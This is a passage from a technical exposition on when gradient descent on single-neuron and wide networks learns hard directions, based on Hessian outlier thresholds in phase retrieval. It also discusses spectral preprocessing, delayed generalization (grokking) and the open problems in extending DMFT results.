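where $d$ goes to infinity before $t$. Montanari and Wang prove that above $\delta^*(t)$ the Hessian after $t$ steps has a negative outlier whose eigenvector correlates with the signal. Below $\delta^*(t)$, none of its lowest eigenvectors does. To extend the result to the limit, they assume that the DMFT process settles down as $t$ grows.

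A network with many neurons has one such matrix per neuron. When $m$ is large, the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue changes by at most order $1/m$ due to the part that couples the neurons. The weight of a sample in the matrix for neuron $j$ then simplifies to $\ell'(y,\hat y)\,\sigma''(\langle v_j,x\rangle+b_j)$. The threshold $\delta_{\text{NN}}$ is the smallest threshold among the neurons.

### Phase retrieval with one neuron

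Montanari and Wang computed the threshold for noiseless labels $y=z^2$ and two activations. The first is GeLU, $\sigma(u)=u\,\Phi(u)$, a smooth version of $\max(u,0)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The second, $9(1-e^{-u^2/9})$, is close to $u^2$ for small $u$ but never exceeds 9. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, so $\ell'$ stays between $-1$ and 1.

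The values of $\delta^*(t)$ come from simulating the DMFT equations with 900,000 random samples per step and searching for the sample ratio at which an outlier appears. The simulations ran for up to 25 steps, and the results were extrapolated to long times.

| | GeLU | Quadratic-like |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\eta$ | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| $\delta^*$ at the random start | 4.35 | 2.0 |
| $\delta^*$ after 10 steps | 5.85 | 3.2 |
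| Extrapolated $\delta_{\text{NN}}$ | 6.05 | 3.6 |

The thresholds rise because fitting the labels removes negative curvature, as it did in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments. For a GeLU neuron with $u=0$, a sample has $G\approx-0.80$ if its label exceeds the prediction by more than 1, but $G=0.25$ if the prediction equals the label.

The experiments used 1000 to 4000 dimensions, with 60 runs of at most 1000 steps at each sample ratio. A run counted as a success if its final overlap reached 0.5. For both activations, the success rate rose from nearly zero to nearly one around the predicted threshold. This agreement is closer than one might expect at these sizes, since Bonnaire and colleagues saw success rates in phase retrieval drift with $\log d$. One likely reason is that the GeLU threshold rises by only about 40% during training, compared with almost sixfold for their loss with $a=1$,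 so a run has less chance to succeed early by following curvature that later disappears.

The threshold is 12 times $\delta_{\text{alg}}=0.5$ for GeLU and about 7 times for the quadratic-like activation. Starting the GeLU neuron from the optimal spectral estimate instead of random weights lowered the observed transition about fivefold, to roughly 1.2 samples per dimension. At that ratio, the spectral estimate already has an overlap of about 0.5. A run counts as a success if gradient descent only preserves this overlap, so the improvement comes mainly from the starting point.

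### Where the factor of twelve comes from

The noise that enters the trained projection $u(t)$ is independent of $z$. The weight of each sample in the Hessian is therefore a function of its label and some irrelevant noise, $G=\Gamma_t(y,\zeta)$. Montanari and Wang show that the informative outliers are the same as those of the simpler matrix

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Gamma_t(y_i,\zeta_i)\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

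in which each $\zeta_i$ is independent of the data. Learning the hard directions is thus equivalent to a spectral method whose preprocessing function the user has not chosen directly. The loss, activation, initialization and step size determine it. Krzakala and colleagues connect this analysis with other work that treats early training of the first layer as power iteration or as a spectral estimator.

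The preprocessing of a GeLU neuron differs from the optimal function even when $u=0$. Its weight $T=-G$ is then $-0.25$ for a label of 0 and $0.80$ for every label above 1, whereas the optimal function continues to distinguish between large labels and gives labels near zero much more negative weights. The random projection $u$ adds to the mismatch because the second derivative of GeLU, $\phi(u)(2-u^2)$, where $\phi$ is the normal density, changes sign at $|u|=\sqrt2$. At the start of training, about 16% of samples lie beyond this point, and those with large labels get a slightly negative weight when it should be positive.

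The threshold of a spectral method is $\delta_{\text{alg}}/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the method's rescaled weights $U$ and the ideal weights $m(y)$. If the bulk of the eigenvalues still extends below zero at the transition, a threshold of 6.0 corresponds to $\rho\approx0.29$ and a threshold of 3.6 to $\rho\approx0.37$.

Gradient-based algorithms can avoid such a poor match. Montanari and Wang point out that, for a single signal, one can design a loss for which a gradient-based algorithm imitates power iteration on the optimal spectral matrix, and so achieves weak recovery at every $\delta>\delta_{\text{alg}}$.

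When the initialization is very small, as in the networks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the preprocessing can be written explicitly. Suppose that $\sigma(0)=\sigma'(0)=0$ and $\sigma''(0)>0$, and that the initial weights have length $d^{-C}$ for a large enough constant $C$. Gradient descent is then approximately power iteration with preprocessing $\ell'(y,0)$, up to sign, and the weights align with the top eigenvector before they grow too long for the approximation to hold.

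The squared loss gives the raw labels, which fail in phase retrieval at every fixed $\delta$. The Huber loss caps them. If it becomes linear at an error of $M$, then

$$T(y)=-\ell'(y,0)=\min(y,M).$$

Solving $\mathbb E[U^2]=\mathbb E[U\,m]$ for this function gives a threshold of about 2.1 when $M=1$ and about 0.72 when $M=4$. The latter is close to 0.62, the lowest possible without negative weights. As $M$ tends to infinity, the weights approach the raw labels again and the threshold grows without bound.

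The quadratic-like activation satisfies the conditions for this calculation. With the same loss, $M=1$, its predicted threshold is 3.6 when the weights start at length one and about 2.1 when they start tiny. With tiny initial weights, the neuron aligns with the signal while its predictions are still close to zero, before it can overfit.

### Delayed generalization

In some training runs, the error on new data stays high long after the training error has fallen, and then drops, often abruptly, which is called grokking. Montanari and Wang's theory predicts it for sample ratios moderately above $\delta_{\text{NN}}$. At first, the echoes fit the training labels, but the projection of a new input remains independent of its label, so the training loss falls without a matching fall in the test loss. Later, the negative outlier of the Hessian amplifies the small random overlap with the signal, and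 the test loss falls too.

In a run with 5000 dimensions and 17.5 samples per dimension, a GeLU neuron's overlap with the hidden direction stayed near zero for about 80 steps, then rose. The training and test losses then converged near 0.6. They did not fall to zero because a single GeLU neuron cannot reproduce $z^2$ for both positive and negative $z$.

Four other runs in 5000 dimensions, with a step size of 0.5, varied the sample ratio:

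| $\delta$ | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | The overlap stayed near zero throughout |
| 10 | The test loss fell late, after about 300 steps |
| 15 | The test loss fell after about 100 steps |
| 50 | Fast learning, with almost no gap between training and test loss |

The delay grows near the threshold because the outlier lies closer to the bulk. Far above the threshold, the network has too much data to overfit noticeably, so it shows little delayed improvement. The predicted value of 6.0 assumes a step size of 1.5, so it is uncertain exactly where it lies relative to these runs, although all four outcomes fit it. The quadratic-like activation and the ReLU, $\max(u,0)$, produced the same pattern, even though the ReLU has no second derivative at zero and the theorems don't cover it.

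Such a curve alone is weak evidence for a transition in the Hessian. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a different solvable model and derive formulas for the length of the plateau. They find that initialization, signal strength, weight decay and sample size can produce similar learning curves through distinct mechanisms. To attribute a delay to the Hessian transition, one would need to measure the Hessian during the plateau and check that the eigenvector of its negative outlier eigenvalue points towards the signal.

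### From bounded time to logarithmic time

The theorems cover the Hessian after a number of steps that stays fixed as $d$ grows. Over this period the network provably does not learn the hard directions. The claim that $\delta_{\text{NN}}$ determines whether it learns them later is a conjecture based on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

The argument is that the small random overlap, which DMFT treats as zero, grows exponentially along the negative outlier of the Hessian, as it did in Bonnaire and colleagues' runs. For example, if each step multiplies the overlap by 1.05, it reaches order one after about 87 steps in 5000 dimensions.

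A proof would have to follow the weights throughout this time, while the Hessian keeps changing and small approximation errors accumulate. It is also open whether gradient descent must fail below $\delta_{\text{NN}}$. There, the lowest eigenvectors of the Hessian contain no information about the hard directions, but gradient descent might still find them in some other way over much longer times.

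Chen and colleagues have completed such a proof for AMP in phase retrieval. They write each iterate as an exact sum of a signal part, a Gaussian part and a remainder, and show that the remainder stays small throughout weak recovery, which takes on the order of $\log n$ iterations. Their proof relies on AMP's correction terms, which gradient descent lacks, but Celentano and colleagues expect that their proof technique for DMFT can extend beyond bounded times.

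With unlimited data, the two phases are easier to analyse. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a network with two ReLU neurons that learns from the labels of another such network. From small weights, gradient flow on the expected loss first finds the easy direction, the bisector of the two hidden directions. It then approaches a saddle point and escapes along the direction that separates the two neurons. The dimension affects only the escape, which takes logarithmic time. This supports the picture of a saddle between two phases, but with unlimited data there is no overfitting and no threshold in $\delta$. Even this model still lacks a high-probability analysis of the escape time from a random start.

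### How far the result extends

The theorems require bounded first and second derivatives of both the loss and the activation. Without these bounds, single samples can have arbitrarily large negative curvature, so the bulk may have no lower edge for an outlier to separate from. The theorems cover the squared loss only if the labels and the activation are bounded, so they do not cover it for noiseless phase retrieval. Strictly speaking, they do not cover the Huber loss in the experiments either, because its second derivative jumps where the loss becomes linear.

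The analysis also requires either a single neuron or a very wide network. Montanari and Wang observed a transition near 3.5 samples per dimension for a GeLU network with five neurons, compared with 6.0 for one neuron. They measured the largest overlap between any neuron and the signal. It is unknown whether the threshold continues to fall with width. When they increased the width from 4 to 12 in proportion to the dimension, the transition moved to a slightly larger $\delta$.

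Annesi and colleagues found that the Hessian of a very wide network whose neurons compute squares can reach the optimal threshold of $1/2$ at random weights. The second derivative of a square is constant, so the factor $\sigma''(\langle v_j,x\rangle)$ adds no noise to the preprocessing. For GeLU, this factor varies from sample to sample at any width, so the threshold need not approach $1/2$.

Montanari and Wang chose the step sizes of 1.5 and 0.25 by comparing accuracy across a grid of values. Since $\delta_{\text{NN}}$ depends on the step size, the values 6.0 and 3.6 apply to training with these tuned step sizes and are not determined by the activations alone.

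In practice, networks usually train on small random batches. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) derives an exact dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) description of this case over a bounded number of passes through the data. When the batch is a vanishing fraction of the data, the limiting dynamics depend on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size rather than on the batch size alone. Each sample enters only a few batches per pass, so the random choice of samples does not average out and appears in the equations as a process that jumps at random times.

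If the learning rate is very small for the given batch size, the equations reduce to gradient flow. Otherwise, stochastic gradient descent can reach minima that generalize differently from those of gradient flow. The network's predictions on the training data then have a different distribution, and so do the weights in the Hessian. The threshold for small batches, which nobody has calculated, may therefore differ from $\delta_{\text{NN}}$ for full-batch training. Fan and Wang leave the long-time behaviour of their equations open.

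The last restriction is on the inputs. Celentano and colleagues prove that the DMFT limit is the same for many distributions of independent input coordinates, as long as their tails are no heavier than Gaussian. The Hessian result needs a stronger assumption, because the conditioning step uses properties specific to Gaussian matrices. Montanari and Wang list non-Gaussian and correlated inputs as an open problem, including inputs that have low-dimensional structure themselves.
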